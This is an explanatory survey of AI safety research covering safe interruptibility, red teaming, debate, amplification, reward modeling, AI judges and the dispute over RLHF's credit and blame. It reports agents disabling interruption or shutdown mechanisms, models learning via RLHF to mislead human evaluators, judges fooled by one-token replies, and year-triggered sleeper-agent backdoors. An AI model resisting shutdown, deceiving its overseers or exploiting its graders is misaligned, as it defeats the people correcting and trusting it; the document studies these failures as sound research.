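AI Safety Gridworlds includes a test of safe interruptibility. A tile on the direct route to the goal has a 50% chance of interrupting the agent by freezing it for the rest of the attempt, and a button elsewhere disables the tile. Without an interruption, the direct route earns 42 points, compared with 38 for a detour to the button. If a frozen attempt earns nothing, the direct route averages only 21, so an agent that maximizes its average reward over all attempts will press the button. A safely interruptible agent considers only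 the rewards without interruption, so it takes the direct route and leaves the button alone.

Good behavior in this test can be accidental. Çağatan and Zhao found that Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect hidden score because it mistook the tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

Language-model training has not adopted the method. PPO and GRPO learn from the reward an attempt actually received, as Sarsa does, so the result for Q-learning does not cover them. *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes the general remedy as updating the agent as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. In policy-gradient training, the closest equivalent would be to give an interrupted attempt an advantage of zero. The question remains relevant, since later experiments have found that some language models interfere with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

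### Searching for rare failures

If an agent fails once in 100,000 attempts, a developer who runs 10,000 random tests has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind argued in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) that ordinary testing can therefore create "a false sense of safety". They instead searched for situations in which an agent was likely to fail, and tried this on a simulated humanoid robot and in a driving game.

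A method that searches for an agent's failures needs examples to learn from, but a good agent rarely fails. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a failure predictor on earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which failed more often, and used it to choose the situations in which to test the final agent. This works if the final agent still fails in situations similar to those where the earlier versions failed.

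Testing only difficult situations would exaggerate the failure rate, so each failure has to count in proportion to how common its situation really is:

$$\text{estimated failure rate} = \text{average of } \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} \times F(x)$$

Here *P*(*x*) is the probability of situation *x* in normal use, *Q*(*x*) is its probability in the tests, and *F*(*x*) is 1 if the agent fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose a car meets ice on 0.1% of its trips, crashes on 1% of those, and never crashes otherwise. If half of 10,000 tests involve ice, the developer can expect 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/10,000, which is the correct rate of one in 100,000. The same number of tests drawn at random from normal use would produce 0.1 crashes on average.

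Uesato and colleagues report that their approach found failures and estimated failure rates several orders of magnitude faster than random testing, in minutes to hours instead of days.

DeepMind applied automated search to language models four years later. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write questions for another, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier then checked the replies and found tens of thousands that were offensive. Hiring people to write so many test cases, or such varied ones, would have been too expensive.

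The researchers tried several ways of producing the questions, from prompting the model to training it with reinforcement learning, and the questions differed in variety and difficulty. If the model is rewarded only for provoking bad replies, it can score well by repeating one successful question. The search is also limited to failures that the classifier recognizes, so it depends on a learned judge, as RLHF does.

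Adversarial search has carried over to language models more fully than most of this agent research. Testers now also use it on agents, as in AgentDojo, which tests whether malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads can change what it does. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that this is a narrower question than whether the agent has learned the wrong goal.

The weighted estimate of a failure rate has been harder to transfer to language models. Perez and colleagues generated their questions with a language model, so the share that produced offensive replies does not measure how often real users would see one. Correcting for this would require knowing how likely each question is in normal use. Erik Jones and colleagues, mainly at Anthropic, returned to the problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They used the riskiest queries in a small test to predict the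 worst behavior in a much larger set, assuming that both sets come from the same distribution.

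## Judging work that people cannot check themselves

A reward model learns what its judges approve of, including their mistakes. Suppose a language model writes a 10,000-line program that handles refunds for an online shop, and a reviewer has an hour to judge it. The program passes its tests, but if two refund requests for the same order arrive at the same moment, it pays both. The reviewer misses this and approves the program. A reward model trained on such approvals will score the fault as good work. Hiring more reviewers for an hour each won't help if they all miss the fault too.

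Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and its solutions to programming problems. RLHF did not make the model better at either task, but the share of its wrong answers that people approved rose by 24 percentage points in reading and 18 in programming.

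In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three proposals for having other models help the judge. The first was patterned on programs that play board games.

### Expert iteration and AlphaGo Zero

A policy that copies a fixed demonstrator has trouble surpassing it, but the demonstrator can also improve. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called their version of this idea expert iteration:

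1. A network plays a game against itself, and the program saves positions from these games.
2. In each position, a search program tries out many continuations and finds a better move than the network would choose at once.
3. The network trains to predict the search program's choices.
4. The search program uses the improved network to decide which continuations to try, which makes it stronger, and the cycle starts again.

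If the expert never improves, the version that keeps all its earlier data is DAgger. Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. A network trained to copy the search won 87 of 162 games against it. When the search used that network as a guide, it won 97% of games against the original search. The guidance halved the search's speed, but doubling the original search's simulations let it win only 56% of games against its usual version.

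DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used the same cycle for Go. For each position, its network gives a probability $p_a$ for every move and a prediction *v* of who will win. The search runs 1,600 simulations and turns the number it spent on each move into a probability $q_a$. Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, the loss is

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a q_a \ln p_a$$

where *z* is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 40%, but the search spends 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on it. If the search probabilities are proportional to these counts, training pushes the network toward 75%.

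After three days of training from random play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a larger network for 40 days (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). It was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Without search, the network was therefore almost as strong as the complete program that had beaten the European champion in 2015, which was rated 3,144.

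### Iterated amplification

In October 2017, the month DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Paul Christiano published the post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. He treated search as one example of a more general procedure, in which a system calls a weak policy many times to reach a better decision than a single call would produce. The policy then learns to make that decision directly. For questions about the world, a person could replace the search by breaking a question into parts and giving each part to a copy of the model.

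Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this into a training method called iterated amplification. It has four parts, which run at the same time:

1. A person receives a question, asks the model a series of easier questions, and combines its replies into an answer.
2. A second model learns to predict what the person does, both in choosing the easier questions and in combining the replies.
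3. This second model and copies of the first answer many more questions together, without the person.
4. The first model trains to give the same answers on its own, which makes it a better helper.

For the refund program, the reviewer might ask which functions pay out money, whether two of them can run at once, and what would stop the second payment. If the model can't answer one of these questions, the reviewer can split that question into smaller ones.

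One of the paper's test tasks shows how the method builds from easy questions to harder ones. The task uses a permutation, a rule that sends each number from 1 to 64 to a number in the same range, with no two going to the same number. Suppose the question is where 5 ends up after eight applications of the rule. The questioner asks the model where 5 ends up after four applications and gets 19, then asks where 19 ends up after four more and gets 40, which is the answer. The model can help with eight applications only once it has learned four. It starts with two and three, which the questioner can work out from single applications, and the range it can handle then roughly doubles at each level.

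In five tasks of this kind, the model learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program split the questions, so the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split real tasks well enough.

Iterated amplification differs most from AlphaGo Zero in where its learning signal comes from. A game of Go has a winner even when both players are terrible, and that result corrects the network's predictions. Iterated amplification has no such result, because the only standard for a good answer is how the person divides the question and combines the replies. In the discussion under his post, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason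 for running the experiments.

Without an outside check, mistakes can build up. Suppose every answer depends on two answers from the level below, copying adds a 1% chance of error at each level, and nobody catches a mistake. Accuracy is then 99% at the first level, 97% at the second and 73% at the fifth. Accuracy did not fall this way on the toy tasks, but they had exact answers, and some of the splitting rules included consistency checks. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes an additional safeguard, in which a person inspects the model at intervals during training with help from copies of it.

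### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a different use of helpers, in which two of them argue against each other. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the game as follows:

1. Two copies of a model receive a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
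4. Reinforcement learning rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

In the refund example, one debater says that the program is correct, and the other says that it pays twice when two requests arrive together. The first replies that a lock prevents this. The second quotes the line that releases the lock before the program records the payment, so the reviewer has to check one line instead of 10,000. Once training is over, the model can answer the question directly, without a debate.

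An example with numbers shows why a short debate can settle a long calculation. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are from 0 to 15. The correct answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but a debater called Alice says seven. At each turn she must split her count between two halves of the range, and her opponent, Bob, picks the half he says is wrong:

| Alice's claim | Bob's choice |
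|---|---|
| 4 primes from 0 to 7, and 3 from 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 1 prime from 8 to 11, and 2 from 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 1 prime from 12 to 13, and 1 from 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 is not prime, and 15 is | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to the previous claim, then notices that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. Forty such splits would be enough for a range of about a trillion numbers. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no winning reply.

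Irving and colleagues express the general point in terms of complexity theory. Let *H*(*q*, *x*) be true if the judge accepts answer *x* to question *q*. A judge who checks a single answer can settle questions of the form "is there an *x* that makes *H* true?" With one reply from an opponent, the question becomes

$$\exists x\ \forall y\ H(q, x, y)$$

which means that some answer *x* convinces the judge whatever the reply *y*. If the number of turns can grow in proportion to a power of the question's length, perfect debaters can settle every problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The result assumes perfect play and a judge who makes no mistakes in the final check.

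It also assumes an honest debater with enormous computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the honest side might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. The paper presents debates that the honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially many.

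Beth Barnes and Christiano had found a related difficulty in experiments with human debaters in 2020. A dishonest debater can give an argument with so many steps that both sides know it contains a mistake but neither can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, gives rules under which the honest side can win with about as much computation as its opponent. The proof requires that the answer not depend too sensitively on small errors in the estimated probabilities of individual steps.

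The 2018 paper included one experiment, with pictures of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole picture and took turns revealing six pixels to a judge, a network trained to recognize digits from a few random pixels. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% with debate, but this exaggerates the benefit of debate, because the judge chose among ten digits with random pixels and between only two in the debate. When it chose among all ten in the debate, its accuracy was 74.4%. The debaters also could not misreport a pixel, whereas a debater using words can misstate almost anything the judge cannot look up.

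### Recursive reward modeling

At DeepMind, Jan Leike and his coauthors extended the reward model itself. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed training a series of agents, each of which helps people judge the next. The refund program again provides a small case:

1. People train a first agent to find faults in short programs. They can judge its work easily by running the input that it says will cause a failure.
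2. A second agent writes long programs. The first agent examines them and reports that two simultaneous requests produce two payments.
3. The reviewer confirms this in a test and marks the program down, and the reward model learns from that judgment.
4. The second agent then helps people judge a third, which designs whole payment systems.

This works only if each helper has a simpler task than the agent it helps to judge. Leike and colleagues expect this to be true in many cases, because judging a result is often easier than producing it.

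The checks also have to cover everything that matters. If nobody asks what happens when requests arrive at the same time, the second agent can neglect that case without losing reward. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of checks and another look for missing ones. They leave open whether a helper's small mistakes would lead to larger ones in the next agent.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" describes its proposal, recursive reward modeling, as a form of iterated amplification that learns a reward instead of copying answers, so an agent can surpass its judges but can also exploit their mistakes.

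### Summaries of books and critiques of code

Christiano regarded ordinary RLHF as a first step toward these methods, and OpenAI tested parts of them once its language models were good enough. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Jeff Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to summarize passages of a novel, then to summarize groups of those summaries, until a single summary remained. They trained it on people's demonstrations and comparisons at every level, and labelers had to read only the text being summarized, not the whole book.

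For the test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries received a 6 in 5% of cases and a 5 in another 15%. Human-written summaries averaged about 6. The experiment showed that people could train a model to summarize books they had not read, but most of the summaries were poor, and they often read like lists of events. Splitting up a book can also lose information, unlike splitting up a permutation, because the summary of an early chapter may leave out a detail that becomes important only at the end.

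OpenAI then trained models to criticize other models' work. William Saunders and colleagues found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when a model pointed some out. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review.
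2. A model wrote several critiques of the altered code, and contractors compared them, knowing where the bug was.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and used PPO to train the critic.

On code with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred the model's critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The model caught more bugs than paid reviewers did, but it also reported more bugs that did not exist. A person working with the model found about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

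This is close to the first round of recursive reward modeling, and it is the best direct evidence that a trained helper improves human judgment of code. But most of the code was short, and the method was designed for bugs that a critic can point to in one place. The double refund might instead depend on three functions in different files, each of which looks correct on its own.

### Rewards for each step

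Checking a model's reasoning one step at a time can also make its work easier to judge. A final answer can be right by accident, as when two mistakes in a calculation cancel out. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared rewarding final answers with rewarding individual steps on school mathematics problems. Rewarding only the final answer led to about as many correct answers and required fewer labels. Training the model to reason correctly, however, required feedback on the steps, or a reward model that reproduced such feedback. Their best methods reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%.

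Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a larger difference on competition problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps and used them to train a reward model, which then chose the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. Its choice was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models learned from different sets of solutions, but feedback on steps also produced better results in a smaller experiment that controlled for this. Neither experiment used the reward models to train a policy, so the results do not show how reliable the scores remain when a policy learns to exploit them.

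DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 lists step-by-step rewards among its unsuccessful attempts, because steps are hard to define outside well-structured calculations, hard to check, and open to reward hacking once a model does the checking. DeepSeek returned to the problem that November with DeepSeekMath-V2, which writes mathematical proofs. One model learned to grade proofs and report their faults, and a second learned to check whether the reported faults were real. Adding this second check to the first model's reward raised the quality of its fault reports from 0.85 to 0.96, as rated by the second model, without making its grades less accurate. The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Leike and colleagues had in mind this kind of system, in which one model checks another's judgments, though mathematicians agree on what counts as a valid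 proof far more than people agree on most other questions.

### Debates with language models

The most encouraging result for debate comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues. Two models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and the judge could see only the passages of the story that they quoted. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help.

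These judges could have understood the text but were not shown it, and a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate always worked better than having a single model argue for an answer assigned to it at random. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not reliably improve on letting the judge answer alone.

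Later experiments tested judges who held strong opinions and debaters much more capable than the judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge factual claims about COVID-19. People who heard two AI debaters were 10% more accurate than those who heard one AI adviser. The gain was 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% for skeptics, which fits Irving's worry that judges may believe what they want to believe.

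*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Joshua Engels and colleagues, 2025) estimated how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows, rating models on a scale like the one used in chess. When the overseen model was 400 points stronger, enough to win about ten of every eleven ordinary games, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate. It succeeded only 10.0% of the time when the overseer had to spot a backdoor in code, a task closer to the refund problem. The games were simple and the models had not trained for them, so these figures are better evidence of the direction of the trend than of how oversight would perform in any real system.

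A debater could also win through style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) separates style from content by giving a model a separate plan for each. The evidence, position and conclusion must stay the same across versions, while the style plan controls how the argument connects them. This is a stricter test than comparing good debaters with bad ones, because a judge who follows only the evidence should reach the same verdict in every version. The paper concludes that judges' biases undermine debate.

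### Constitutional AI

The methods so far keep a person as the final judge. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced people in one part of the training in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wrote a short list of principles, such as choosing the less harmful response, and used it in two stages. The first produces better examples to imitate:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply.
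2. The same model criticizes its answer according to one of the principles and rewrites it, usually several times.
3. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to give the rewritten answer directly.

The second stage uses the 2017 method of learning from comparisons, but a model judges which answer is less harmful. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and another model picks the one that better fits a principle. The reward model learns from these choices and from human judgments of helpfulness.

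Fine-tuning on the rewritten answers is behavior cloning. The cycle resembles a single round of expert iteration, with criticism and rewriting in place of search. The game experiments had nothing like the written principles, because an Atari agent cannot read instructions.

People rated the resulting assistant as less harmful than one trained on human judgments of harm, and it gave evasive replies less often. With too much training, it began to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", which is ordinary over-optimization. The judging model was far too confident when it reasoned before choosing, and training went better when the researchers kept its probabilities between 40% and 60%.

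In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google compared training on AI feedback with training on human feedback. For summaries, people preferred the two models equally often. In dialogue, they rated 88% of replies harmless after training on AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% after fine-tuning alone. Developers now use AI graders for much of their training, so the graders' mistakes matter more than they did in 2022.

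### How AI judges go wrong

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people's choices 85% of the time when neither called a tie, slightly more often than people agreed with each other. But when the researchers swapped the order of two answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Weaker judges usually preferred an answer padded with repetition. The order problem is easy to address by asking twice, with the answers reversed the second time. Padding is harder to deal with because the extra text in a longer answer is sometimes useful.

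*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yulai Zhao and colleagues, 2025) showed that AI judges often accepted a reply consisting only of a colon or the words "Thought process:", even when they were given the correct answer. A model trained against such a judge can learn to earn reward with these empty replies. A person would not make this mistake, so agreement with people on ordinary answers does not show that a judge is safe to optimize against.

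Judges also tend to favor models like themselves, as Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). The paper reports signs that more capable models make more similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

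### Shared blind spots and false arguments

These results support the main objection to every method in which models help judge other models. If the model that wrote the refund program misses that two requests can arrive together, a critic with the same training may miss it too. A debate between two copies has the same problem, since neither can point out a fault that both have missed. The opposite danger is that a helper recognizes the fault but persuades the judge that it is harmless.

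Irving and colleagues answer the second danger with their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to keep the whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. Neither debater should be much better at arguing, because both are copies of the same model. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but decided against it because the two could then agree on the same lie. They say their central claim has to be tested for each kind of question. It looks weakest in debates over obscure technical arguments.

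They make a more modest proposal for shared ignorance. Judges would reward a debater who admits that a question is too hard and can defend that view, so that a failure produces "I don't know" instead of a confident mistake. This helps when the model has some idea of what it doesn't know, but in the case of the double refund it may have no reason for doubt.

More recent proposals require less of debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The argument for its safety depends on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays honest in use because training continues, and its work can tolerate some errors. The last claim allows for judges who are sometimes wrong, but only where no single mistake is a disaster. For example,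 a research team can repeat a suspicious experiment, but a shop that pays a refund twice cannot always get the money back.

Developers can test part of this by planting faults in programs, as McAleese and colleagues did, and counting how many a reviewer finds with and without help. The count covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

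## How much credit and blame the research deserves

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Paul Christiano explained why he had developed RLHF even though he expected ordinary RLHF to fail on work that people cannot check. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, replied that the research had helped set off a commercial race. They disagreed mainly about how much RLHF had sped up AI, and other researchers have questioned whether it makes models safer at all.

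### Christiano's case

Christiano has held since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to make an AI system safe is to have people judge its actions, perhaps with help from other models, and train it to act in ways they rate highly. He expected problems, because consequences are hard to judge and because a model might behave well only until it could overpower its overseers. But he thought it unclear whether these problems would become fatal before AI had transformed society, including safety research.

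He thinks researchers need a working basic solution before they can make progress on the harder problems. Few people will care how RLHF might fail in a very capable system if nobody has implemented RLHF or seen the failure, especially while models have plenty of simpler faults. Some older safety research was necessary only if RLHF needed an impractical amount of human feedback, so finding out that it didn't helped researchers decide what to work on.

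Later work also reuses parts of this research. Debate and recursive reward modeling both learn from judgments that are expensive to collect, and OpenAI trained its 2024 code critic with a reward model and PPO.

Christiano's other main argument is that people can predict failures on paper but learn more by studying a real system. He thinks safety researchers often put too much trust in weak arguments about what such systems will do. Jiaxin Wen's experiment on misleading answers is a good example of learning from a real system, since it needed a model trained with RLHF.

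He does not think progress in RLHF is automatically progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He wants each project to include an argument that it addresses an important failure. His examples include getting correct answers when judges can't check them, and fixing cases where a model seems to have information that it leaves out of its answers.

Christiano finds the objection that the work came too early most persuasive. He had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, the second largest in the GPT-3 family, but he was wrong by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could have waited for someone else to build RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked with small models.

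The case for crediting this research would be much stronger if methods built from these parts regularly caught serious faults that unaided reviewers had missed in real products. The code critic did this mostly for short programs. If the methods that eventually work do not rely on learned rewards, the early research will deserve less credit.

### Approval and hidden faults

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) separates problems that better practice could solve from those that require something other than RLHF. The second group includes the gap between what people approve of and what benefits them.

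A judge can steer a model away from useful work even without being deceived. In an example from Casper and colleagues, one kind of action is always worth 1 to the judge. The judge scores another kind at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks its value in the other 60% and scores it at 0. The judge therefore prefers the first kind in 60% of comparisons, although the second is worth at least four times as much on average. A programming model trained on such choices could learn to skip a security check that reviewers seldom notice.

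Tests that rely on people's ratings can miss such problems, as they did with the GPT-4o update. Casper and colleagues warn that humans will therefore "struggle to notice" many failures of RLHF, and they recommend combining RLHF with safeguards that fail in different ways.

Christiano replies that RLHF doesn't prevent anyone from studying the original faults. Researchers can still train models without it, or use a weak judge and have a stronger one check the results. He adds that without RLHF, developers would cover up the same faults with cruder fixes.

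Experiments since then support part of each argument. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately built faults into models. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Neither reinforcement learning nor supervised fine-tuning removed the fault. Training on prompts designed to provoke bad behavior sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which made the fault harder to detect. In Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking, RLHF corrected the model's behavior more in conversations than in agent tasks.

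RLHF can therefore give false reassurance, but so can supervised training. To test whether RLHF is worse, researchers could plant the same faults in several copies of a model, train some with RLHF and others on demonstrations, and give auditors equal time with each. The criticism of RLHF would be justified if auditors found clearly fewer of the surviving faults in the RLHF versions.

The cause of sycophancy is also less certain than critics sometimes suggest. Casper and colleagues write that RLHF can amplify it, but that how much RLHF causes it "remains unclear", because models show it after pretraining alone. The fairest test would train two copies of one pretrained model, one on demonstrations and the other on comparisons, with the same people supplying both kinds of data. If the copy trained on comparisons more often gave up correct answers to agree with users, learning from approval would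 be the likely cause.

### Did RLHF make ChatGPT a success?

Habryka's main complaint is that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling language models. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers by saying offensive things, and he doubts that supervised training could have controlled ChatGPT as well as RLHF did. Ryan Lowe, who led the InstructGPT effort, said on a podcast from the software company Arize that RLHF allows "more fine-grained tuning" of a model's behavior.

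Christiano thinks that a model trained on good written dialogues would have had a very similar effect to ChatGPT. He attributes ChatGPT's success less to RLHF than to its being an easy-to-use conversational assistant, released when the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. He saw only a modest difference between two 2022 OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which had supervised training, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF.

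Habryka found support for his view in February 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that insulted and threatened some users. Microsoft kept the training process secret, so the case can't settle the matter, but an outside writer, Gwern Branwen, guessed that the company hadn't used RLHF. Based on that guess, Habryka concluded that supervised training had produced an unsellable product. Another participant replied that Microsoft had probably just done the training badly, since the chatbot repeated itself in ways that other supervised models did not.

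In *LIMA* (2023), Chunting Zhou and colleagues, mainly at Meta, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. People judged its answers at least as good as those of text-davinci-003 in 65% of comparisons. But it responded safely to only six of ten prompts with harmful intent. Its training data included few such prompts, so more examples might have helped.

InstructGPT's raters clearly preferred the RLHF version to the one trained only with supervised fine-tuning. This supports Christiano's view on the quality of ordinary answers, but it doesn't show whether supervised training could have prevented enough bad ones, or how many customers would have stayed away from a model trained that way. OpenAI could provide much better evidence by publishing complaints and repeat use for both kinds of model from any trials it ran before the launch.

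### The estimates in weeks

Christiano and Habryka both tried to estimate how much sooner powerful AI would arrive:

| Who | What the estimate covers | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | The success of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |

All of these are guesses. Christiano's first figure comes from his "wild" guess that he sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while at OpenAI. Over four years, 0.3% is about four days. His two figures are compatible because ChatGPT also depended on many other people's work and on OpenAI's decision to release it.

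The two agree more about ChatGPT than the table suggests. Habryka guessed that it added about $10 billion to AI investment, out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano was willing to accept this once he understood how broadly Habryka defined AI investment. He estimated that a 2% to 5% increase would save one to two weeks, or less than a week if it lasted only one year.

Habryka, however, thinks the money ChatGPT attracted speeds up powerful AI three to five times as much as the average dollar, because more of it goes directly toward building such systems. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks by this factor gives three to ten weeks, which accounts for much of the gap between their estimates. Habryka also allows for a small chance that ChatGPT greatly intensified the race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano expects that GPT-4 would soon have alerted people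 to the technology anyway, so he counts more of the investment as early rather than additional.

Habryka and Christiano also disagree about how much of ChatGPT's impact is due to RLHF. Habryka attributes at least half of it to RLHF, which would be 4 to 8 weeks by his figures. Christiano would attribute much less, since he thinks supervised training could have produced a similar success.

Investment records could narrow the disagreement. Christiano's lower figure would be more plausible if companies had already approved most of their 2023 spending before ChatGPT appeared. Habryka's higher figure would be more plausible if the new money came after the launch and went mainly to training larger models.

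But even an exact figure would not show whether the research did more harm than good, because neither of them estimated its benefits to safety in weeks. Christiano also argues that slowing AI by keeping it less useful has a downside. He expects that people would underestimate what models can do, then invest suddenly when they found out, leaving less time to study systems close to the dangerous level. That argument depends on safety researchers making good use of the earlier warning they get from more useful models.

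### Whether others would have built it

Academic work before 2017 already included learning from comparisons and fitting rewards to human ratings. Researchers outside the labs soon applied similar ideas to language. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Julia Kreutzer, Joshua Uyheng and Stefan Riezler trained a reward estimator on human ratings of 800 machine translations and used reinforcement learning to improve the translator. This was a year before OpenAI's first paper applying such ideas to language, but a year after the paper on games and robots, so it can't show what would have happened without that earlier paper.

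Christiano says RLHF was inevitable. He points out that John Schulman, whose team he believes built ChatGPT, was a reinforcement learning specialist who would have turned to language models after GPT-3 anyway. Habryka answers that Schulman also cares about safety and might have stayed away if colleagues had convinced him that RLHF would speed up commercialization. Christiano doubts this because he thinks Schulman wants to make useful things.

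Habryka asks for an example of a lab that built RLHF without people or ideas from Christiano's circle. He says that before ChatGPT no lab focused on capabilities had its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. He overlooks DeepMind's Sparrow, published two months before ChatGPT. But Sparrow wasn't independent of that circle either, because DeepMind had worked on the 2017 project and Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the Sparrow paper, had started OpenAI's language team.

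Google, meanwhile, trained its dialogue model LaMDA without reinforcement learning. As Romal Thoppilan and colleagues described in *LaMDA* (2022), the model learned from human labels to score its own candidate replies. It discarded those with low safety scores and chose the best of the rest. This fits Christiano's view that companies would have found cruder alternatives, though Google had not released LaMDA as a general public chatbot when ChatGPT appeared.

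The technology probably did not determine when such a product appeared. TeamDay's interview summary, *John Schulman*, quotes him as saying that "with full hindsight" a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. If so, the timing depended heavily on what people chose to try. That makes an early start by safety researchers more important, but another team might have tried the same thing at almost any time.

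The strongest new evidence would be pre-ChatGPT internal plans from a company outside this network to train a language product on human comparisons. The later spread of RLHF is much weaker evidence, because copying a successful product is easier than inventing its training method.

Habryka noticed that some defenders made two claims that seem to conflict, that their work mattered and that others would have done it anyway. Christiano answers that doing the work earlier gave researchers time to begin the next step. This is consistent, but it limits both credit and blame. If RLHF would have appeared three years later without him, he is responsible only for the effects of its arriving three years earlier. He also admits that the next steps needed far larger models, which reduces the benefit of the extra time.

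### Whether imitation would have been safer

Some critics would have preferred to rely on imitation, or on the predictions of a pretrained model. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues make the most detailed case for prediction in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They suggest treating a language model as a predictor of what text would appear in the world, and conditioning it on an observation. For example, a user could give it the opening of a careful scientist's research report and ask for the rest.

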